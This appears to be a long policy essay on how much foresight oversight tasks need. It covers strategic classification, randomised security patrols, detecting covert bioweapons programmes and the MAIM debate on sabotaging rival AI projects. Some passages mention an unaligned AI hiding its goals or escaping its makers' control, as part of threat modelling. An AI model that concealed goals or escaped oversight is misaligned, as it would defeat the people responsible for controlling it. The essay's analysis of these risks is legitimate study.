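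| Judging it | 1 for a declared run; 3 for a suspected secret one | Checking the records and comparing the total with the limit; interpreting incomplete evidence |
| Responding | 0 | Refusing a licence or reporting the run |
| Revising the rule | 2, or 3 if developers respond to the limit | Forecasting efficiency |

The response is grade 0 only because the guardian passes the case on. Deciding what a government should do about a developer who refuses to stop is a separate and much harder problem.

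A rule-bound system could do more of the detection work when the compute threshold is higher. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer needs about 79,000 H100s. At that size, counting and comparing can cover most of the work, although a developer could still hide a site. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs only about 80 H100s, so investigators will spend much more of their time working out who might have them.

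## What happens when opponents learn the rule?

A limit on training computation gives some developers a reason to stay just below it, and a list of dangerous DNA sequences gives some buyers a reason to look for a dangerous sequence that isn't listed. These are examples of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Computer scientists have studied how far a rule writer can allow for this in advance, both when people want to pass a test and when attackers choose a target.

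### Setting a test that people will try to pass

Children from homes with more books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads. The number of books would then be a poor guide to how well a child will do.

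Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change how they look before the Jury applies it, which they will do if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. The Jury wants to judge people correctly as they were before they changed anything. It therefore has to work out how people would respond to each possible rule, and publish the rule that will be most accurate once they have responded.

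*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example in which people with a score of 50 or more deserve to pass, and anyone can raise their score by up to two points. A pass mark of 50 would also let in people who started with 48 or 49. Raising the pass mark to 52 keeps them out, while everyone who started with at least 50 can still reach it. The Jury's decisions are then all correct again, but people who started with 50 or 51 must make an effort to gain points they shouldn't need.

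The higher pass mark works because everyone can add the same number of points to their score. A guardian can't count on that, since a terrorist may be willing to do far more to pass a check than an honest researcher. If undeserving applicants can add five points and deserving ones only two, a pass mark of 52 lets in undeserving people who started with 47, 48 or 49. A pass mark of 55 keeps them out but also rejects deserving people who started with 50, 51 or 52. Any mark in between lets in some undeserving people and rejects some deserving ones.

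It is better to test something that the wrong people can't fake without giving up much of what they want. Hardt and colleagues tried this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious website defeats its purpose. A filter that accounted for how much spammers would lose by making such changes beat a standard one, even when the researchers had misjudged those losses and spammers did only a little to disguise their messages.

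The Jury's calculation is manageable when costs have a simple structure, as the price of extra books does. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The school could also keep its rule secret, but rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out by seeing who gets in. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate a secret rule from data in this way. Secrecy also makes forecasting harder for the Jury, which has to predict what people will believe about the rule as well as what they will do.

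### Guarding at random

A security game models attacks in a similar way. A defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how often to protect each one, and an attacker watches for a while before deciding where to strike. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds.

In the simplest case, there is one guard and two targets, worth 4 and 1. An attack on a guarded target fails, but if the target is unguarded, the defender loses its full value. The attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible.

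| Time spent guarding the first target | Expected loss if the attacker chooses the first | Expected loss if the attacker chooses the second | Loss the defender should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The defender does best by guarding the first target 80% of the time, which makes both targets equally attractive to an attacker. If p is the share of time spent guarding the first target, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) from an attack on the first target and p from an attack on the second. These are equal at p = 0.8.

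Carrying out this plan is a grade 0 step. Each morning the guard draws a random number from 1 to 10 and goes to the second target only on a 9 or a 10. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, as long as nobody reveals the day's number in advance. Choosing the odds was a grade 3 step because somebody had to predict the attacker's response to each possible choice, but they only had to do it once.

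### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport. Before that, they had set up one checkpoint a day and rotated it between roads in a fixed order (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). An attacker who watched long enough could work out which roads would be clear.

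*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR works. It needs a list of the roads and the probability of each type of attacker, such as terrorists or smugglers. It also needs estimates of what the police and each type of attacker would gain or lose for every combination of checkpoint and attack. From these figures, ARMOR calculates how often to use each set of checkpoints, then draws a schedule at random with those probabilities. In an example with two checkpoints and three possible locations, one of them much less valuable, it might choose the two valuable locations together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

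Officers can override the schedule, for instance if they have a tip about a particular road. The program warns them when a change would seriously distort the odds.

The evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer is weaker than one would expect from *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), which counts deployed systems like it among the most successful practical uses of game theory. In the model, three dog patrols scheduled by ARMOR protected the terminals better than six patrols assigned at random with equal odds, but this result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts. In laboratory games, volunteers who earned money for successful attacks also did less damage against ARMOR's schedules than against equal-odds schedules.

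At the airport, officers found firearms at seven stops in January 2009 and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, call these figures encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got through or how many attackers stayed away. The police had also received a larger budget and were running more checkpoints, so the results may not be due to the schedule.

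### A randomised trial of checkpoints

A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives better evidence that unpredictability helps. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned police stations to three groups. The first always checked for drunk drivers at the best location, the second rotated checks among the three best locations on random days, and the third held no extra checks. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

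The number of drunk drivers caught per night fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but stayed steady at the rotating ones. Many drivers had probably just changed their route to avoid the fixed checkpoints, so a police chief who looked only at these figures could have wrongly concluded that those checkpoints were working better. Rotation may have moved some of the danger too. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the trial by a crime policy research centre, notes signs that daytime accidents rose in areas with rotating checkpoints.

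The best schedule also depends on what drivers already believe. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers learned very quickly but at first hardly expected to meet police on some roads. In simulations based on those beliefs, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince drivers that the police were checking every road. If drivers had understood the police strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road.

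### When the model is wrong

In the two-target example, the 80% rule is safe against wrong guesses about the attacker's aims, because the defender expects to lose 0.8 whichever target the attacker chooses. A defender who thinks they know those aims can try to do better. If the attacker only wants publicity and values both targets equally, guarding the first target 51% of the time is enough to steer the attack to the second, for an expected loss of 0.51. But if the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the same schedule leads to an attack on the first target and an expected loss of 1.96.

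ARMOR also bases its odds on assumptions about what attackers want. Taylor and colleagues found that quadrupling the estimated damage from successful attacks barely changed its schedules. But they warn that arbitrary errors in the estimates could change the best schedule in arbitrary ways.

Leaving a target off the list can be worse. If there is also a third target worth 3 that nobody listed, the guard will never go there, and the defender will lose 3 to an attacker who notices. If the target were listed, the best plan would be to guard the first target 57% of the time and the third 43%, for an expected loss of about 1.7. The second target would get no protection, because even unguarded it would be worth less to the attacker than an attempt on either of the others.

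Opponents can also find an option that nobody had thought of, as fish sellers did in Chile. Selling hake there is illegal in September, when this overfished species reproduces. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial in which government inspectors visited some markets and could fine sellers $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent people posing as shoppers to find out who was still selling hake.

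As in Rajasthan, unpredictability helped. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Inspections on a predictable schedule cut it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The sellers adapted to the inspections as well as to the schedule. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. The researchers had not expected this trick and learned about it from their shoppers. Across all the schedules, inspections alone cut open sales of fresh hake by 18 points but total sales by only 13 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

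Each visit also gives sellers a chance to learn what inspectors overlook. Frequent inspections appeared to work less well than infrequent ones, cutting sales by 7 points rather than 16, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

A campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake in September was almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and the Chilean government later expanded it. Such a campaign makes illegal sales less profitable whichever trick the seller uses.

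### How fast must someone revise the rule?

A rule writer who can list the opponent's options and estimate what each is worth can plan for them in advance. Whoever carries out the rule then needs no foresight, even if the opponent knows the rule. But if opponents can invent new options, as the fish sellers did, somebody has to keep looking for those options and revising the rule.

How quickly officials must revise a rule depends on how quickly opponents learn to get around it. If smugglers need 60 days to find a way around each new rule at a port, and officials then need 30 days to notice and fix the gap, the port is exposed for a third of the time. Officials could reduce this to a fifth by noticing and fixing each gap in 15 days, or by slowing smugglers down so that they needed 120 days. Random inspection schedules can make the rules harder to work out, and so can inspecting less often if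 each inspection teaches opponents something.

The share of time may be the wrong measure for a catastrophe, since one shipment of a dangerous virus could be enough to cause one. The rule writer then has to find the gap in the rule before an opponent does.

Revising a rule very quickly changes how opponents adapt to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) compares a spam filter that stays the same for months with one that retrains every few hours. Spammers who adapt once a week can write messages to beat the first filter as it stands, but against the second they have to predict how the filter will change in response to their messages. In some settings in the paper, both sides did better when the filter reacted quickly.

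However, an automatic method of revision is also a rule that people can learn. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing program to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back online. The drivers took advantage of how quickly the program revised its prices, which it did almost immediately.

Some of the revision is still easy to automate. ARMOR needed less than 80 seconds to calculate the odds for dog patrols with four types of attacker, so it could produce a new schedule soon after someone corrected the list. Discovering that the list is wrong takes longer. Software can help by learning from past attacks, but attackers adapt after a success or failure and may not yet have tried some targets. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security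 games*, designed a model that allows for both problems, partly by measuring how similar untried targets are to those already tried.

Unlike a spam filter, which receives new examples every hour, a guardian against pandemics may have no past attacks to learn from. The people who write its rule need other sources, such as informants, near misses and testers hired to try to get past the rule. Officers on the spot can also report things that don't fit the list, as the shoppers in Chile did. If opponents find gaps faster than a committee can close them, the system may have to revise its own rule, which makes it harder for people to check the current version.

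## What does it take to find a covert bioweapons programme?

A government with a secret biological weapons programme can mislead investigators in ways that a smuggler or a fish seller can't. It controls the laboratories, the customs records and the officials who answer questions, and it can make them all fit the same false story. A guardian may have to use evidence the government supplied to work out what it is hiding.

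The same machines and processes can make medicines or weapons, so an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Production can also be so small that a weapons laboratory may look like any other building on a university campus, whereas training a very large AI model takes tens of megawatts of power. A state that makes its own DNA also doesn't have to place orders that a company could screen.

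### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans almost every country from developing disease as a weapon, but it has no inspectors. It relies on national laws and voluntary reports, which vary in quality, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research centre. The Indian defence institute MP-IDSA (2024) puts the convention's 2023 budget at $2.1 million, which paid for meetings and a support unit of four people.

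Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) before the United States rejected it in 2001. In 2022 the member states set up a working group that resumed discussion of verification. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block it. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an independent account of the talks. But they can withdraw all of that agreement if they don't agree on the whole report, and the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

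Full agreement would still not send inspectors anywhere. The draft would create another working group, whose job would be to develop verification measures.

The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged biological attack, but such investigations are little help in finding a programme whose weapons nobody has used. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of the investigation procedures, which date from 1989, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

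On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, reports that the White House published no plan with the speech. American officials returned to the subject at an event in Geneva on 15 December, advertised in the flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He mentioned verification at the end but did not explain what AI would contribute to it.

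### Biopreparat and the people who left it

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, and disguised it as civilian research. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how it was exposed.

The first public sign of the Soviet programme was an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed causes such as tainted meat, but the affected neighbourhood lay just downwind of a military biological facility. An investigator could test the two explanations by checking where people fell ill, since a leak would mainly affect people downwind, while tainted meat would affect people wherever shops sold it. Western governments were suspicious, but the Soviet Union kept the true cause hidden.

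In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A second insider, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and gave further details.

No fixed test can show whether a defector is telling the truth. He may exaggerate to seem more valuable, or he may still be working for the government he claims to have left. His interviewers have to work out what a person in his job would have seen, which claims they can check independently, and what a planted defector would say differently.

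The British and American governments also had to decide when to use the information. President Bush didn't raise it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their December 1989 meeting, when they also had to discuss the future of Germany. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. By then Soviet officials had argued about how much to reveal. In January the Foreign Ministry had proposed exchanging some information with the United States, but it dropped the idea a day after the defence minister objected.

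The day after the protest, a senior official named Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their president as well as to the outside world. A guardian that had intercepted Gorbachev's mail would therefore have learned a false version. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Decades later, in remarks hosted by the National Defense University, a US official was still accusing Russia of never having shown that it closed the programme.

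### The missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq claimed that its biological work had consisted of ten people writing ten basic research papers.

The inspectors examined Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. In April 1995 the United Nations (1995) published the inspectors' figures:

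| | Growth medium |
|---|---|
| Imported by one Iraqi agency in 1988 | nearly 39 tonnes |
| Used by all Iraqi hospitals in a year | less than 0.2 tonnes |
| Found by inspectors | about 22 tonnes |
| Unaccounted for | about 17 tonnes |

At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted the hospitals almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for at most five years, and the hospitals would have used less than one tonne in that time.

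Comparing these totals is a grade 1 step, but first somebody had to suspect that growth medium was worth counting and that foreign sellers might have records Iraq couldn't alter. In December 1994 the inspectors wrote to several governments asking about sales. The news agency JTA reported that Israel sent them copies of documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq ten tonnes of growth medium.

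Iraq explained the gap by saying that officials had ordered far too much by mistake and sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and the paperwork after the war. The inspectors considered what else would be true if this had happened. Hospitals in calm regions should have received some of the medium too, but Iraq said that none had. Officials should have used the 22 tonnes still in storage to replace what the other hospitals lost, but they hadn't tried. Iraq also admitted that documents it had presented as proof of the deliveries were "recreated".

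On 1 July 1995, Iraq acknowledged an offensive biological programme but denied putting any agents into weapons. It repeated the denial in early August, in what it called a full and final disclosure. A few days later General Hussein Kamel, who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records. The chief inspector hadn't yet spoken to Kamel, but Iraqi officials presumably expected the general to talk and wanted to give their own account first.

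### The error of 2003

The inspectors could never fully account for Iraq's weapons, because in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them and much of the evidence. They also couldn't trust what Iraq said about the destruction. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, and used the extra six to hide the fact that it was making its own engines. So inspectors could find a discrepancy when there was nothing left to find, or miss one because someone had invented an entry.

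According to the Commonwealth Institute, inspectors still couldn't verify what had become of about 2.2 tonnes of growth medium just before the 2003 Iraq war. American intelligence had cited gaps in Iraq's accounts in its October 2002 estimate, and said that Iraq might have made two to four times as much of some agents as it admitted. The US Senate later examined these claims in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. American analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpile after the invasion.

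*Misreading Intentions*, a secret CIA review from 2006 that the National Security Archive has published, faulted the agency's analysts for failing to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would have. According to a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), they had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and was mostly telling the truth by the end of 1995. In another passage, quoted by Time, the reviewers say that Iraq's clumsy but genuine attempts at openness seemed to confirm that it could hide evidence.

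A calculation with invented numbers shows how leaving out a possibility can produce this error. Suppose analysts consider only two cases and think them equally likely. Either a state still has its weapons, or it destroyed them and kept the records. Records would be missing 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second, so if the records are missing, the analysts will be 90% sure that the state has weapons. But there is a third case, in which the state destroyed both the weapons and the records. If all three cases were equally likely at the start, the chance of weapons given the missing records is only 45%.

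Treating openness as a sign of guilt is a separate mistake. If a state's release of documents is evidence that it has weapons, its refusal to release any must be evidence that it does not. An analyst who becomes more suspicious in both cases is not learning from the evidence.

Poor reasoning is only part of the explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the classified estimate and the version the CIA published a week before Congress was due to vote on using force. Iraq's record wasn't clean either, and the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American team that searched the country after the invasion, suspected that Iraq meant to resume its biological programme one day.

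### A hundred false alarms

Covert programmes are rare, so most of the sites that even an accurate detector flags will be innocent, as with DNA orders. Suppose 10,000 sites worldwide have equipment that could be used for medicine or weapons, and five of them are illicit. A detector that catches 90% of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag, on average, 4.5 illicit sites and about 100 innocent ones. A flagged site would therefore have about a 4% chance of being illicit.

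The detector is still very useful, because a flagged site is more than 80 times as likely to be illicit as one picked at random. But if it has a 90% chance of detecting each illicit site, independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that it misses at least one of the five.

A second, equally accurate test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. Applied to the 104 flagged sites, it would leave about four illicit sites and one innocent one. In practice, the errors will probably overlap. A large vaccine factory might trigger one test because it buys a lot of growth medium, and the other because it has a lot of equipment for using it. If the second test also flags half of the innocent sites on the list, about 54 sites remain, and only one in thirteen is illicit.

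Nobody knows the true error rates, because there have been too few confirmed programmes to measure them. The rates would also change. If governments learned how the detector worked and cut its success rate from 90% to 20%, its list of flagged sites would be almost as long but would contain only one illicit site on average.

### Where to look next

An inspector with 104 suspect sites and a small staff needs questions whose answers would differ between innocent and illicit sites. Asking whether a vaccine factory grows microbes doesn't help, because the answer is yes either way. Asking who received its last ten deliveries is better, since a real factory should have customers who can confirm them. The inspectors in Iraq used this kind of question when they asked why nobody had resupplied the hospitals.

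Finding a covert bioweapons programme requires understanding the people in a government well enough to predict how they would behave with a programme and how they would behave without one. A deceptive government will prepare for the obvious questions, perhaps by arranging some real deliveries to support its cover story. An innocent government may behave oddly out of pride or fear of its neighbours. In 2003 American analysts had a fairly good idea of how Iraq would behave if it were guilty, but a poor idea of how it would behave if it were innocent.

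The inspectors in Iraq also had to plan where to concentrate their effort. They wanted to watch the technologies Iraq was known to have mastered, and to check at the border for things it couldn't make itself and would have to import. Both choices depended on knowing how far the old programme had got, so they kept pressing Iraq about its past even when their task was to prevent a future programme.

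The next decision is whether to accuse the government. Suppose a correct accusation does 500 units of good and a false one does 100 units of harm. An accusation is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds one in six. A single flag from the detector is not enough, because it gives a chance of only about one in 25. The harm also depends on how governments react. An accused government may expel inspectors. In the summer of 1995 Iraq threatened to end all cooperation with them unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. Other governments may ignore the next warning if this one proves false. If the accusation serves as a reason for war, the harm can be far greater. Time magazine counts 4,486 American and 318 allied soldiers killed in the Iraq war, as well as untold thousands of Iraqis.

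### What fixed tests can do

A rule-bound system can do some of the work. It can compare total imports with declared use, flag a ministry that suddenly buys 200 times its usual amount of something, and check a sample from a site against a list of dangerous microbes. At chemical sites in Iraq, the UN ran 30 remote-controlled cameras and 15 automatic air samplers, and tagged equipment so inspectors could see whether anyone had moved it.

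Each of these methods has a weakness in biology. Microbes multiply, so an inspector who has accounted for every gram today can't be sure how much there will be next month. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe for good reasons, such as making a vaccine, so finding it in a sample doesn't prove that the laboratory is working on weapons. Import records help only while a state has to import. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq decided in the 1990s to produce its own growth medium, though the group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used it for weapons. Cameras and samplers cover only the sites on the inspectors' list. In April 1995 the UN inspectors warned that they couldn't be sure their list of biological sites was complete, because Iraq hadn't explained its past activities.

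A fixed rule may be more useful for deciding when to begin an investigation. The International Science Council (2025) proposes that states agree in advance on specific scenarios that would trigger one. No single government would then have to make the accusation. Whoever writes the scenarios still has to anticipate that some states will try to stay just outside them.

### Could AI find the pattern?

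*The Invisible Inspectors*, from the American scientist Robert Malone's newsletter Malone News, makes a much stronger claim for automation. It argues that AI could monitor compliance with the convention by continuously analysing data, instead of relying on physical inspections. The AI would search DNA databases, scientific papers, supply chains, environmental sensors and financial records, and use epidemic models to tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones.

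Part of this is plausible. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, also wants systems that can connect signs that look harmless on their own. But it treats detection as one part of a nine-measure strategy, and considers a state programme a harder target than a lone individual. Fluegel finds both enthusiasm and scepticism about AI among experts on the convention, but nobody who thinks AI could close the verification gap by itself.

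The three historical cases suggest where pattern-finding software would help. Given the sales records, it would have flagged the missing growth medium in Iraq immediately. With Biopreparat, it might have flagged biologists who stopped publishing, but it would have had trouble proving what they were doing instead. In 2002 it could easily have made things worse, because a system trained on Iraq's behaviour up to 1995 would have treated Iraq as deceptive and gaps in its accounts as signs of weapons, roughly as the analysts did.

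*The Invisible Inspectors* tests its method on the origins of the COVID-19 virus, focusing on a laboratory in Wuhan. This is a weak test because the virus's origin is still disputed, so there is no agreed answer to check the result against. Examining one laboratory already under suspicion also doesn't show how many innocent ones the system would flag. A better test would run the system on thousands of ordinary sites, with a few simulated programmes hidden among them by people trying to beat it.

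Access is a further problem. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI could help states compare and interpret the information they share, but it can't create a verification regime that they haven't agreed to. Without the right to visit a site, a guardian may be unable to resolve a suspicion, however good its software is.

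Besides matching patterns, a more capable AI might propose several explanations for a gap, work out what each predicts, and question a defector's story. But this is still grade 3 reasoning, so using AI this way would save human effort without reducing the foresight the duty needs.

### Which steps need foresight

| Step | Grade | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | 3 for the tests; 4 for an inspection system | Choosing what to count when states will try to hide it; persuading nearly every government to accept inspectors |
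| Noticing a case | 0 for a sample; 1 for accounts and trade; 3 for sites not on any list | Comparing and adding up; working out where a government would hide a programme |
| Judging it | 3 | Comparing innocent and guilty explanations; assessing informants |
| Responding | 0 for requesting an explanation; 4 for confronting a government | Sending a standard request; planning protests, visits and negotiations with allies over years |
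| Revising the rule | 3 | Finding out what the tests missed and how states have adapted |

Judging a suspected bioweapons programme is harder than judging a case in DNA screening or compute monitoring, where advance registration or training records could settle many cases. A government under suspicion can supply any document it likes, and its intentions are much harder to check.

The guardian can make its first response less provocative by sending the same request to sites chosen at random. If it asks 104 random sites for an explanation as well as the 104 flagged ones, the chance that a site receiving a request is illicit falls from about 4% to 2%. A government could then answer without seeming to admit that it was under suspicion, and the system sending the requests would need only the list and a source of random numbers.

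## What does it take to stop a rival's unaligned AI project?

A guardian that suspects a rival of building an unaligned AI has to interdict the project, which means stopping it by denial, sabotage, seizure or force, and then deal with whatever the rival does next. It may have much less time than UN inspectors had when Iraq couldn't account for 17 tonnes of growth medium. The inspectors could ask for an explanation and wait for the answer, but questions alone won't end the danger from a rival's AI.

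### How one judgement rests on another

Suppose the guardian learns that a foreign company is buying an unusual number of AI chips. The guardian's analysts have to work out whether the chips are for a dangerous project, how close that project is to success, whether its AI would be unaligned, how to stop it, and how the rival and other governments would react.

A government can't judge the progress of a rival's AI project until it knows what the project's chips are for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Any estimate of how many months those officials had left to act would be worthless.

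The guardian's options depend on how much time remains before the project succeeds. If success is five years away, the guardian can negotiate or try to cut off the project's supply of chips. Cutting off the supply won't work three weeks before success, because the rival already has the chips it needs.

How a guardian can stop a project also depends on whether the AI is unaligned. Developers who wrongly believe that their AI shares their goals are in danger themselves, so good evidence of misalignment might persuade them to stop, unless they suspect a trick to slow them down. That reason to stop doesn't apply if the AI obeys its developers. The guardian will struggle to tell which kind of project it faces. As Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) note in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, it is hard to check a complex AI for hidden goals, and a foreign guardian would usually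 have to do it without access to the AI.

Each uncertain step also lowers the overall probability. If the analysts are 80% sure the project exists, 60% sure it would then succeed, and 50% sure a successful project would produce an unaligned AI, the chance of an unaligned AI is 24%. An official who hears "probably" or "even odds" at every briefing could easily believe that an unaligned AI is more likely than not.

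A government can't undo a missile strike if it later finds the strike was a mistake. The strike also shows the rival which sites the guardian could find and reach, so the next project will be harder to spot. Waiting can be just as irreversible if an unaligned AI escapes its makers' control in the meantime.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that governments will disable a rival's AI project before it can produce a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction.

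Under MAIM, a government doesn't have to decide whether a rival's AI is unaligned, which is one of the hardest judgements to make. If the rival loses control of the AI, other countries are in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it can dominate them. The guardian also has many more targets, since an AI that safely obeys its makers is as good a reason for sabotage as one that doesn't.

The sabotage would start with covert operations that spoil training runs. If the rival carried on, the sabotage could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to build data centres away from cities, inspect one another's sites, and learn to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

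Their main example of a destabilising project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. For example, if a recursion made research ten times as fast, a country with a six-month lead would make what used to be five years of progress before its rival started its own recursion.

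### Can anyone see the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, so it shares the aim but doubts the method. The first three conditions concern the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin:

- A rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.
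- The guardian can monitor the line.
- The guardian can tell the rival clearly where the line is.

The guardian must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened penalty must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take both into account.

Recursive self-improvement makes a poor red line because a company can approach it gradually. Suppose AI systems do 10% of a company's AI research this year, 40% next year and 80% the year after. No particular day separates assisted research from autonomous research, so the company can argue at each stage that little has changed.

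The line may also leave too little time to act. If a government needs 30 days to detect a recursion, 14 to decide what to do and seven to attack, its response takes 51 days. That is fast enough if the recursion takes six months to produce a superintelligence, but too slow if it takes two weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. MIRI considers it plausible that the recursion would be too fast for a response.

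Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The government could threaten assets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

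Arnold adds that the chips and data centres governments count may be the wrong things to watch, because a better algorithm can reduce the number of chips a project needs. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Monitoring many laboratories is also harder than monitoring one, and a rival may spread false reports to make its progress look slower. Even successful spying can increase tension, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

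Poor visibility is especially dangerous when the stakes are this high. Suppose a government thinks that failing to stop a real superintelligence project would be 100 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. It should attack whenever the chance that the project is real exceeds about 1%. A rival that understands this will expect the government to attack on very little evidence, and so has a reason to strike first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

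Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since governments were spying on one another's technology before anyone proposed MAIM. But their reply addresses only the objection that MAIM creates the danger. A guardian following their strategy would still have only poor evidence for deciding whether to attack.

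They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example only partly supports their claim, because other countries may not have wanted to black out the United States, and a recursion, unlike a nationwide blackout, isn't obvious when it happens. An ambiguous line also needs someone to interpret it in each case and predict how the rival will interpret it. That is grade 3 reasoning, which a government can't hand to a rule-bound executor.

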